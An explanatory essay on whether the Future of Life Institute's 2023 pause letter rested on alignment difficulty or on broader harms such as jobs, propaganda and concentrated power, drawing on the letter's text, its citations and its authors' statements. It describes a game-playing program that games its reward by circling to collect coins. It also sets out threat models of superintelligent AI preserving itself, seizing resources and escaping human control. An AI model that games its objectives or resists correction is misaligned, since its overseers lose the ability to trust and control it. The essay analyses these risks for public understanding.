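# Did the 2023 six-month AI pause letter rest on alignment difficulty or on broader harms?

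## What was the pause letter, and what is being asked about it?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit organisation. In it, FLI called on all artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but no pause followed.

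People signed the letter with very different worries. Some feared machines that nobody could control, while others were concerned about propaganda, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. FLI's short text included all of these concerns, so it is unclear how far the demand for a pause depended on one unsolved technical problem, getting AI systems to do what people intend. The answer affects what would justify ending a pause. If the demand depended on that problem, solving it would remove the case for stopping, but if it depended on propaganda or unemployment, a system that did exactly what people intended could be as worrying as one that didn't.

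### FLI, GPT-4 and the demand

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and it was already among the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Its stated mission, quoted in VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, is to "reduce global catastrophic and existential risk from powerful technologies". Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. This history is only weak evidence that the letter was about runaway machines, because an organization's mission is weak evidence about any one document and FLI had also backed the European Union's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons, as its *FAQs about FLI's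 Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) points out.

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, four months after its chatbot ChatGPT had made such models famous. It scored highly on many academic tests, but it still made trivial logical errors and invented facts, according to WIRED's report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and was using its technology in the search engine Bing. Google had rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. This competition was the "race" that FLI hoped to interrupt.

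Training is the stage at which developers build a model by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips. A training pause would therefore have left GPT-4 on the market and allowed most AI research to continue. FLI said that only a very small pool of companies could train anything larger. The letter does not define "more powerful", but FLI's FAQ suggested a ceiling on the total computation in a training run, which most researchers took as a fair proxy for a model's power. FLI also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, though it did not say how to verify it. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and developers would work with policymakers on a list of governance measures.

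### Dates, false names and signature counts

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), treated that day as its anniversary in *The Pause Letter*. The public saw it about six days later, when somebody shared the text on social media before FLI's embargo ended. VICE gives the publication date as Tuesday, 28 March. The TIME report by Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, is time-stamped 12:01 a.m. New York time on 29 March, which appears to be when the embargo was due to end.

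Meanwhile, pranksters had added fake signatures to the letter. The names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list before the embargo ended. Aguirre told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks, after which Altman's name reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. VICE found that others had signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In response, FLI kept collecting signatures but did not display new ones until it could check them. An early draft of the letter also said that GPT-5 was already being trained, which OpenAI denied. FLI's final version does not mention GPT-5.

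Signature counts vary by source and date. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the number above 30,000, but a PDF copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) from 5 May shows 27,565. That spring, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote of over 50,000 in *Why They're Worried*, their interview study of early signatories. FLI's web page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Vetting probably explains much of the variation, since a count of names received would be higher than a count of names checked and shown. The figures on FLI's own copies of the letter are safer to use, and the 50,000 is an outlier.

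The pause did not happen. A year later, Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom" in which no executive could halt alone. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. OpenAI had told WIRED in March 2023 that it was not training GPT-5, so the lack of an immediate successor to GPT-4 is not evidence that the company complied.

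The idea has come back, and this time some laboratories support it. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed a petition by 1,224 AI workers for regulation to "pace the frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).

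### Alignment, loss of control and the other harms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Struckman and Kupiec illustrate the difficulty with a program that plays a racing game. Its developers want it to race well, so they set it to maximise its score, which usually goes with racing well. But the course contains coins that reappear after a player collects them. Driving in circles to collect the same coins earns more points than finishing, so the program does that instead. It is working as specified, but its developers chose the wrong measure to maximise. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of programs through rewards) and a signatory of the letter, told the two students that developers specify an objective without knowing beforehand which behaviour will satisfy it best.

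When a program makes a mistake in a game, anyone can see it and switch the program off. Large language models are harder to check, because developers can observe their inputs and outputs but understand little of what happens in between, and people use them well outside games. Alignment difficulty, as a reason to pause, is the claim that nobody yet knows how to align or reliably control more powerful systems. OpenAI told WIRED that it had spent more than six months on the safety and alignment of GPT-4 after training it, but that does not quite answer this claim, because the worry was about the next model.

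Loss of control can mean that people are unable to correct or stop AI systems, or that they no longer decide society's course. Tegmark's worst case, as VICE reported it, was that humans would gradually lose control over civilisation, but he described the current risk as losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". The latter is a concentration of power that needs no failure of alignment, because the companies could gain that kind of influence with systems that obeyed them perfectly.

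Concentration of power therefore belongs with the broader harms, which are those that could occur even if AI systems did what their operators wanted. Disinformation, job loss and deliberate misuse are others. Akhil's newsletter mentions a drug-discovery model that researchers had instructed to find harmful molecules instead of medicines. It did as instructed, and in about six hours it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Some broader harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, were already happening in 2023, and many critics wanted FLI to put these present harms first.

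The line between alignment problems and broader harms is not perfectly clear, because both can do similar damage by spreading falsehoods. A chatbot that writes false stories for a propagandist is doing what its user intends, but if it invents a fact for a student who wanted a true one, it has failed at a small task of alignment.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Writers on AI often conflate it with alignment, because in the best-known scenario a powerful system pursues the wrong goal and nobody can stop it. But a group could also cause an existential catastrophe by using an obedient system to build a weapon, if the damage were wide and lasting enough.

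### Two questions that people often merge

The technical question of whether developers can control a system is separate from the question of how much harm would follow, with or without control. The amount of harm depends on what the system can do, where people use it and how well society copes. Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other.

| | Limited harm | Extreme harm |
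|---|---|---|
| **Developers can control the system** | Fraudsters send more convincing phishing messages | A small group uses obedient systems to seize lasting power |
| **Developers cannot control the system** | A chatbot invents facts against its makers' wishes | Systems that nobody can correct or stop end human control of society |

Simeon Campos, who ran the safety start-up SaferAI, told Perrigo he signed because nobody can manage the risks of systems whose own inventors do not know how they work, what they can do or how to limit their behaviour. This concern about control would apply whether a person expected failures to be damaging but survivable or expected the end of the world. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told WIRED that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He signed because he wanted people to gain some experience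 of how models "can be used and misused" before companies raced to build the next one. A signature alone therefore does not show that the signer believed alignment was unsolved or expected extinction.

### Four senses of "rest on"

The claim that the letter rested on alignment difficulty could mean four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Saying that the letter rested on a particular reason could mean that its text explicitly states that reason. This claim is the easiest version to check, but it is fairly weak, because people who want many signatures may include a reason because it appeals to readers, even when the demand doesn't depend on it.

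The claim could instead be about the drafters' motives. FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting a handful of outside experts, and they may have cared most about something they gave only a line. Their own accounts are the obvious evidence, but FLI wrote its FAQ after publication to answer questions and objections, so the FAQ is partly a defence of the letter.

The claim could also be about why the signatories signed. Apart from those few experts, they had no input on the wording, and FLI says they learned of the letter only when it asked them to sign. Some signed despite reservations. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, signed and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. There is little evidence about the other signatories' reasons. Struckman and Kupiec gathered 37 contributions, about one for every 745 names on FLI's May 2023 list.

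The last version of the question is about the argument's logic, not anyone's motives. In this sense, a demand rests on a reason if the argument for it fails without that reason. The test is whether six months without larger training runs would still have been worthwhile if developers in March 2023 had known how to make any system do what its operators intended. The argument might pass this test even if its drafter feared only extinction, or fail it even if a signatory cared only about jobs.

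## What reasons does the letter itself give?

The letter has seven paragraphs and five footnotes. FLI gives most of its reasons in the first two paragraphs, makes its demand in the third, and uses the other four mainly to describe what should happen during a pause. Its reasons include alignment difficulty, broader harms, and complaints about who makes the decisions and about the race between laboratories. Some phrases could fit two or three of these categories.

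### The opening paragraph

The Future of Life Institute's letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". Almost any signatory could accept this claim, since it does not identify the risks and would suit a letter about unemployment as well as one about losing control of AI.

FLI adds that top laboratories acknowledge these risks, and its second footnote cites two press articles as evidence. One is Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), in which Altman worries about disinformation, cyberattacks and jobs disappearing within a few years. He did not share the fear of AI that makes its own decisions and plots to take over, and he called the technology "a tool that is very much in human control". The other is a TIME profile of Demis Hassabis, the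 head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis said that AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilization, and he urged competitors to be more careful, but the dangers the article describes are mostly misuse, bias and disinformation. The two articles are good evidence that laboratory heads took broader harms seriously, but they give little support to what FLI goes on to claim about control, which Altman came close to denying.

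In the letter's next sentence, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) repeats principle 20 of its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 guidelines developed at a conference. The principle is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with matching care. Principle 21 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks". Under principle 10, developers should make sure that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values, and principle 23 is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. So FLI had already published wording on alignment and existential risk, but it chose a vaguer sentence from the same list.

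The letter gives its first specific reason in the third sentence. FLI complains that nobody is planning with the necessary care, and that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to develop and deploy digital minds that no one, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". This is the letter's plainest statement of alignment difficulty. It is also a complaint about the race, and the two are hard to separate because FLI mentions the lack of control while describing what the laboratories are racing to build.

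The three verbs in this sentence concern misuse as well as alignment. Only "reliably control" is close to alignment as such. Understanding a model means knowing why it produces a given output, and predicting it means knowing beforehand what it will do. These two matter for misuse as well, since a company that cannot predict what its model is able to do cannot predict what a criminal could do with it.

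### The four questions

FLI begins the second paragraph by claiming that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model. It then asks four questions, each beginning "Should we".

In the letter's first question, FLI asks whether to let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth". Propaganda is a broader harm, but "untruth" also covers made-up facts that models state confidently. Altman warned about these in the interview that FLI cites, and they are a modest failure of alignment.

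The second question is whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". This is the clearest example of a broader harm among the four. Employers would not hand all their work to systems that ignored instructions, so progress on alignment would, if anything, make this outcome more likely. The mention of fulfilling jobs also suggests that FLI was worried about more than lost income, because people who received generous payments instead of wages would still lose work they valued.

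FLI then asks about nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is as close as the letter comes to describing human extinction. The phrase most likely refers to loss of control, since people would find it hard to correct minds that could outsmart them. But it could also describe machines that never disobey. People use "obsolete" and "replace" about workers and old equipment, and a society could replace its members one role at a time with obedient systems that did each job better and more cheaply. People would still control each system, but they might no longer decide much.

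The last question, whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization", is the most ambiguous phrase in the letter. It has at least three meanings:

- Machines disobey, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. This is what alignment difficulty would lead to at its worst.
- Machines obey, but people come to depend on them so heavily for food, money and administration that switching them off would be ruinous. People would then have lost control through economic dependence.
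- A few companies control the machines and, through them, much of public life. Here somebody is in control, but most people are not.

The third possibility was already familiar in 2023. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which FLI cites, describes how Facebook and Google responded when Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for the media content they distributed. Before the two sides reached an agreement, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. These large companies put pressure on an elected government without any machine malfunctioning, though this was far less serious than losing a civilization.

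It is unclear from the surrounding text which meaning FLI intended. The preceding question, about nonhuman minds, suggests disobedient machines, the question about jobs fits economic dependence, and the next sentence is about technology executives. Tegmark spoke to VICE of losing control in two senses, so at least one person at FLI probably had more than one meaning in mind.

The questions are phrased oddly for a letter about alignment. They begin with "Should we", which is how people ask about a choice, but a misaligned system is a problem because it does things nobody chose. Only the last question contains the word "risk". The other three ask whether people should allow, do or build something.

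### Who decides, and how confident they must be

FLI answers the four questions by saying that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This objection is about who decides, and it is independent of the letter's other reasons. It would still apply if the executives were wise and their systems perfectly obedient. An elected government could meet it by approving the next model, even if nobody knew how to control that model. In the interview that FLI cites, Altman had raised a related worry about which humans would be in control, but he was concerned about rival developers with fewer safety limits, while FLI was concerned about tech leaders like Altman.

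FLI then gives a general rule that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is confidence that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". FLI wants good grounds for this confidence, and more of it for systems with bigger potential effects. Alignment alone is not enough to meet both conditions. An obedient system that mostly served fraudsters would fail the first. The second is closer to a condition about control, but a government can also fail to manage a risk such as mass unemployment when the machines are working properly. The wording of the rule is neutral about where the danger comes from. FLI does not explain who has to be confident, though given the earlier sentence about executives, it presumably did not mean the laboratories alone.

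FLI ends the paragraph by quoting *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replies, "We agree. That point is now."

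The quotation is a clever choice because it makes the demand look like something OpenAI had already conceded in principle, but it contains no reason for slowing down. OpenAI gave different kinds of reasons elsewhere in the same statement. It warned that a misaligned superintelligent system could cause grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too. It also wrote that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if developers did not need the time to solve technical alignment problems. FLI repeated neither warning, but in the letter's closing paragraph it asked for time to "give society a chance to adapt", which matches the reason OpenAI had explicitly separated from alignment.

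### Reasons in the rest of the letter

FLI makes its demand in the third paragraph. In the fourth, it asks for shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but does not specify what they should be safe from. The footnote to this phrase cites AI principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is weaker than FLI's because it allows some reasonable risk.

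FLI then returns to the race, saying it wants only a step back from a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". A black-box model is one whose inner workings people cannot follow, and emergent capabilities are abilities that appear unplanned as models grow. The word "race" occurs twice in the letter, both times describing a race towards systems that people cannot understand or predict. FLI does not complain that competition floods the internet with falsehoods or puts people out of work too fast. These passages are some of the best evidence in the text for the alignment reading, because they base the objection to the race largely on the worry about control.

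The letter uses "aligned" only once, in the fifth paragraph, which is about research. FLI wants developers to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". "Aligned" is sixth of the eight adjectives and gets no special emphasis, although "interpretable", "robust" and perhaps "loyal" are about related problems. "Accurate" has more to do with the question about untruth. The list does not include "fair" or "unbiased".

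In the sixth paragraph, FLI asks for governance measures that include institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions" that AI "will cause". FLI states these disruptions as certain but hedges its most extreme outcomes. It writes elsewhere that AI "can" pose risks, that nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace people and that society would "risk" losing control. FLI also says without hedging that AI can't be reliably controlled, but that claim describes the state of knowledge in 2023 and doesn't forecast harm.

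In the letter's final paragraph, FLI says that society has paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects", and a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Gain-of-function research can make viruses more dangerous so that scientists can study them. People fear it largely because a virus might escape, so it is a fair comparison for AI systems that nobody can control. But many people object to cloning and eugenics even when they work exactly as intended, so the precedents, like the letter's reasons, are not all about losing control.

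### Words that FLI used and words it avoided

The counts below cover the letter's seven paragraphs and five footnotes. They leave out the list of signatories, where "existential" also appears because several of them worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

| Word | Seven paragraphs | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 4 | 1 |
| control | 3 | 1 |
| race | 2 | 0 |
| aligned | 1 | 0 |
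| alignment | 0 | 2 |
| existential | 0 | 2 |
| superintelligence | 0 | 1 |
| extinction | 0 | 0 |

"Alignment", "existential" and "superintelligence" occur only in the titles of works that FLI cites. "Control" occurs three times in the main text: the race is out of control, nobody can reliably control the systems, and people might lose control of civilization. Only the second is a clear statement of alignment difficulty.

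A low count does not mean that the idea is missing from the letter, since FLI did not need the word "alignment" to say that nobody can reliably control the systems. But the counts can correct descriptions that attribute words to the letter that it does not contain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for example, refers to public letters from 2023 that called for a pause "due to concerns of superintelligence" and sometimes compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison comes from a one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published two months after FLI's letter, and that statement did not call for a pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes its own letter as an acknowledgement of extinction risks and FLI's as a call for a training pause.

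Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, published a very different argument the same week as the letter, based openly on alignment. He wrote in TIME that he had not signed because FLI was understating the danger and asking for too little. He objected to the term "human-competitive" because he thought the key issue was what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He expected everyone on Earth to die if that happened, because nobody knew how to make such a system care about people, and he thought solving that problem could easily take thirty years or more. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. FLI's term is milder and covers more harms, since machines that only compete with humans can still threaten jobs or produce propaganda.

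The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence was blunter than the letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". It also required strong public support, a condition that no technical result could satisfy.

The letter also leaves out many broader harms. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ, published on 31 March, listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weaponization and environmental damage. The letter clearly covers only misinformation and labour, although the line about unelected leaders touches on power. Sam Altman pointed to another omission at an event in April 2023, saying that the safety issues of other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4 were "totally left out" (The Decoder,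 *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). He had an obvious interest in criticising the letter, but a limit on training larger models would not have applied to new products built on GPT-4.

### The twelve works in footnote 1

The first footnote is FLI's evidence for the "profound risks" in its opening sentence, and it gives a rough idea of the research behind the letter. Sorted by title, eight of the twelve works are mainly about misalignment or loss of control:

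- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*
- Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*
- Michael Cohen and colleagues' paper on advanced agents that interfere with their own rewards
- Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-risk Analysis for AI Research*
- Richard Ngo's paper on the alignment problem in deep learning
- Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, subtitled "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control"
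- Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*

Three of the papers the letter cites are about social harms. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote on the dangers of large language models, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues on the labour market, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues on ethical and social risks. The last is probably the 2021 DeepMind paper that TIME mentions in its profile of Hassabis. That paper covers how language models could spread disinformation, help governments with censorship or surveillance, and repeat harmful stereotypes.

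In the remaining paper, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can act as an existential risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself. Their standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push countries towards weapons that would. A race between states to develop AI could make such a war more likely, and so contribute to an existential catastrophe with no superhuman machine involved. The paper belongs with Bostrom and Carlsmith if the works are sorted by how bad the outcome could be, but with the papers on social harms if they are sorted by whether a machine has to escape control. The second way of sorting makes the count eight to four.

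Two of the eight works classed under misalignment are also doubtful. "X-risk" in Hendrycks and Mazeika's title is short for existential risk, which can come from misuse as well as misalignment. Tegmark's subtitle, "Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", could cover almost anything. Moving both to the middle group leaves six works on misalignment, three on social harms and three in between. Misalignment's share falls from two thirds to half, but it is still the largest group.

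This is decent evidence that the drafters drew heavily on alignment research, but weaker evidence about what the demand rests on. FLI attached the footnote to a sentence about risks in general, not to the call for a pause, and the list gives each work one entry, so it doesn't show which works mattered most. Familiarity may also explain some of the choices, since Tegmark is FLI's president and Russell was one of the experts it consulted. The title closest to the demand also comes from the smaller group. Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", which is nearly the question that a limit on larger training runs would address, although some of them objected to the letter.

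### The order of the reasons

FLI introduces its demand with the word "Therefore", without indicating which of the earlier claims it follows from. The first specific premise FLI states, before it names any particular harm, is that AI systems cannot be controlled. It then names several kinds of harm, at least one of which, the loss of jobs, could happen without any failure of control. FLI never claims in the letter that propaganda or unemployment would happen because nobody can control the machines, or that they would stop being reasons to pause if somebody could.

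## What did the people who wrote it say they wanted?

The drafters explained the letter within weeks of publication and again after six months had passed without a pause. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, two of FLI's founders, were most afraid of superintelligent AI that nobody could align. But when explaining the letter's purpose, they talked mostly about starting a public conversation and interrupting the race between companies.

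### Who wrote it, and how quickly

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. It doesn't name the staff or the nonprofits, or say what the experts changed. Journalists have credited different people. *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) describes Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, as the organiser, while *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) says Tegmark "helped lead the effort".

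Tallinn described the drafting in April 2023 in *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He remembered an FLI catch-up call on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. By then the columnist Ezra Klein had compared the AI race to summoning minds, and people inside the laboratories were voicing worries in private. Tallinn also mentioned an article by Yuval Noah Harari on the dangers of language models, published around the same time. FLI had some experience with open letters, so it decided to draft one. Tallinn is the only source for the date of the call, but if he is right, FLI dated the letter the next day and had it ready, with more than a thousand signatures, about a week later.

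Tallinn said that several weeks of work would have produced a much better letter, and that FLI had settled for something that felt "okay to put out". That haste is a reason to be careful with close readings of the text, since its writers may never have decided whether "loss of control of our civilization" meant machines that don't follow instructions or companies with too much power.

The drafters argued about the length of the pause, and Tallinn says they put the six months into some drafts and took it out of others. The winning argument was that even a short pause would give people confidence that pausing was possible. FLI also considered that if the laboratories ignored a call for an indefinite pause, people could say that a call for a shorter one would have worked, but nobody could say that about six months. In *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Chace reports a similar argument,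 that a refusal would expose the unhealthy competition between the laboratories, and adds that Tallinn really wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one. So the drafters did not choose six months as an estimate of how long alignment research would take.

### What they said in the spring of 2023

Tallinn told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that FLI had wanted to create "common knowledge" that many people were worried. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. People who were privately worried about AI would learn from a public list of names that others were worried too. The list could serve this aim whatever the signatories were worried about, even if half of them were thinking about jobs and the other half about extinction.

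His second reason was that the laboratories kept saying that care and coordination were needed but never said when. He mentioned the OpenAI statement on AGI that FLI quotes in the letter, and summed up FLI's reply as "how about now?"

In its FAQ of 31 March, FLI gave a more practical aim. Its "central hope" was that the companies racing each other would stop and work out together how to proceed more safely. FLI believed that the companies would like to pause but felt pressure to keep training larger models, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It expected the governance measures to take longer than six months and hoped the letter would help build political will for them.

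Tegmark's first comments were vague about the danger. He told The Boston Globe (reproduced by MIT News) that "we're trying to pause development" so that people could have the benefits of AI "without unnecessary downside". He told Reuters (carried by BusinessWorld) that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

Tegmark was much more specific on 25 April in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). The title refers to a film in which people ignore an approaching asteroid, which Tegmark compared to "unaligned superintelligence". He argued that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, and could drive humanity extinct as a side effect. He compared this to how people wiped out the West African black rhino without hating rhinos, because they were smarter and had other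 uses for its habitat and horns. He concluded that "we need more time" because he and other safety researchers had failed to find a trustworthy plan for aligning such a system, and AI was growing more powerful faster than the knowledge of how to align it.

In the same essay he listed about a dozen broader harms, including bias, surveillance, job losses and threats to democracy, and said he supported more work on all of them. But he added that if unaligned superintelligence caused human extinction, "all other risks will stop mattering", so he clearly ranked alignment difficulty above the other reasons.

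Most of the essay is about AI in general, however, and Tegmark's stated aim for the pause itself was more modest. He wrote that its purpose was "to allow safety standards and plans to be put in place". Standards can protect people from misuse as well as misalignment, and he did not promise that anyone would solve alignment in six months.

Tegmark blamed the race for the lack of time. He thought the heads of AI companies had the best intentions but found it hard to slow down under commercial and geopolitical pressure, because "No player can pause alone". He said the contest between America and China was probably a "suicide race" that neither country would win. That April he also discussed the race at length in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he complained that AI was starting to take over work that people love. The letter's question about "fulfilling" jobs therefore apparently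 reflected a real concern, not just a wish to attract signatures.

Tallinn was just as worried about control. He called the usual way of building large models "summon and tame". A laboratory spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a system without knowing what it will be like, then examines the result and tries to control it. He thought this might not work for much longer as models became more powerful. He put the risk that a training run at the frontier would annihilate the planet at between 1 and 50 per cent, a range so wide that it is better evidence of how worried he was than of the actual danger.

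Tallinn used Anthropic, where he was an investor and board observer, to explain how the race made this worse. Anthropic trained leading models partly because it thought researchers could do the most useful alignment work on the newest ones. Tallinn saw some sense in this, but each new model also risked disaster. A laboratory that fell behind would have nothing up to date to study, so competition could push even a company that cared about alignment into training runs he considered potentially fatal. He described the letter as a call for a "time out in this race". When Labenz asked what could happen during the pause, Tallinn suggested that people would get used to living with systems like GPT-4 and that researchers could study how existing models work inside.

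Both men thus saw the race mainly as the reason nobody could take the time alignment needed. FLI's FAQ is less specific, since companies could coordinate on how to "proceed more safely" with any kind of harm in mind.

### What they said after the pause had failed

On 22 September 2023, six months after the letter's date, Tegmark told Albergotti that his "key goal" had been to legitimise the conversation about whether to slow down. He had sensed a lot of pent-up anxiety among people who kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. He said he had never expected an immediate pause, and that FLI had asked for one on the largest models to give policymaking a chance to catch up.

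Other leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave similar accounts that week. Tallinn said in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and see how people would respond. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Hurst in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (2023) that FLI had not expected such a large response, which included a formal reply from the European Parliament.

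These explanations were convenient by then, because the letter had started a debate but had failed to stop the training of larger models. The claim that the aim was to start a debate is still well supported, because Tallinn had said much the same in April. Bengio, one of the experts FLI had consulted, also hoped to "encourage a greater public debate", as he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*.

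The claim that nobody expected a pause is weaker. In April, Tallinn thought the letter might well lead to one, and he gave double-digit odds both to a pause and to no pause. FLI had called a pause by the companies its central hope, and Tegmark had told The Boston Globe that FLI was trying to bring one about. Chace even describes FLI's strategy as shifting from calling for debate to calling for a pause. Tegmark said only that he had not expected an *immediate* pause, so he and Tallinn may not have disagreed by much. But his remark is poor evidence that FLI as a whole never meant the demand seriously.

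Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the authors had damaged their credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. That would be a serious mistake if FLI was counting on the laboratories to stop voluntarily, but a smaller one if the letter was meant for politicians and the public.

Aguirre put more weight on policy than Tegmark did. In the Future of Life Institute's anniversary statement, he said the letter "wasn't just a warning" because it had also proposed ways to develop AI safely. In the same statement, he accused companies of rushing to build more powerful systems with "no robust solutions to make them safe". He told Axios that Britain's upcoming summit on AI safety was the best hope for "slowing down" development. Axios saw this as a subtle change from the original goal.

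In an article on the letter's first anniversary, in March 2024, Aguirre named only broader harms when he described the risks behind it. He listed misinformation and digital impersonation, automation that would leave millions of people without economic power, terrorists building biological and chemical weapons, and extreme concentration of power, and said there were many more. Elsewhere in the article he objected to "uncontrollable systems" and complained that developers could not tell what their next models would be able to do, but he did not mention superintelligence.

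Aguirre sounded quite different in an interview published in February 2025 on Filan's AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025). He said that FLI still wanted a pause on AGI until there was a much better system for managing the risks. He wanted nobody to build superintelligence without something like a proof that it was safe, which nobody could yet provide. He compared the problem to ten kindergartners bringing in a corporate chief executive to help them. The children would never control the executive, and Aguirre thought controlling a superintelligence might be impossible in the same way.

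Even then, Aguirre had concerns beyond alignment. He told Filan that FLI also worried about power becoming concentrated in AI companies, in governments that used AI to suppress dissent, or in AI itself. He said the last could happen without a single system seizing control, if people left so many decisions to a network of AI systems that they had little say left. This is close to one possible meaning of "loss of control of our civilization" in the letter.

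The change between 2024 and 2025 may have more to do with Aguirre's audience than with his views. He ended the anniversary article with an appeal to lawmakers, but he gave the interview at a workshop for alignment researchers. Both came at least a year after the letter, so they are weaker evidence of what he wanted in March 2023. Tallinn and Tegmark made their statements in April 2023, and these are good evidence that alignment difficulty was the deepest worry of two influential people at FLI. The evidence about Aguirre is more mixed, and there is no comparable evidence for the unnamed staff and nonprofit heads who also worked on the text.

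### Why the letter did not say so plainly

In TIME, Tegmark complained that most people who took AGI seriously talked only about risks such as job losses and bias and ignored superintelligence. He criticised current and former presidents of the largest AI society for endorsing work on a long list of AI risks that omitted superintelligence. Yet the pause letter, which his own institute had published a month earlier, mentions superintelligence only in a book title in a footnote.

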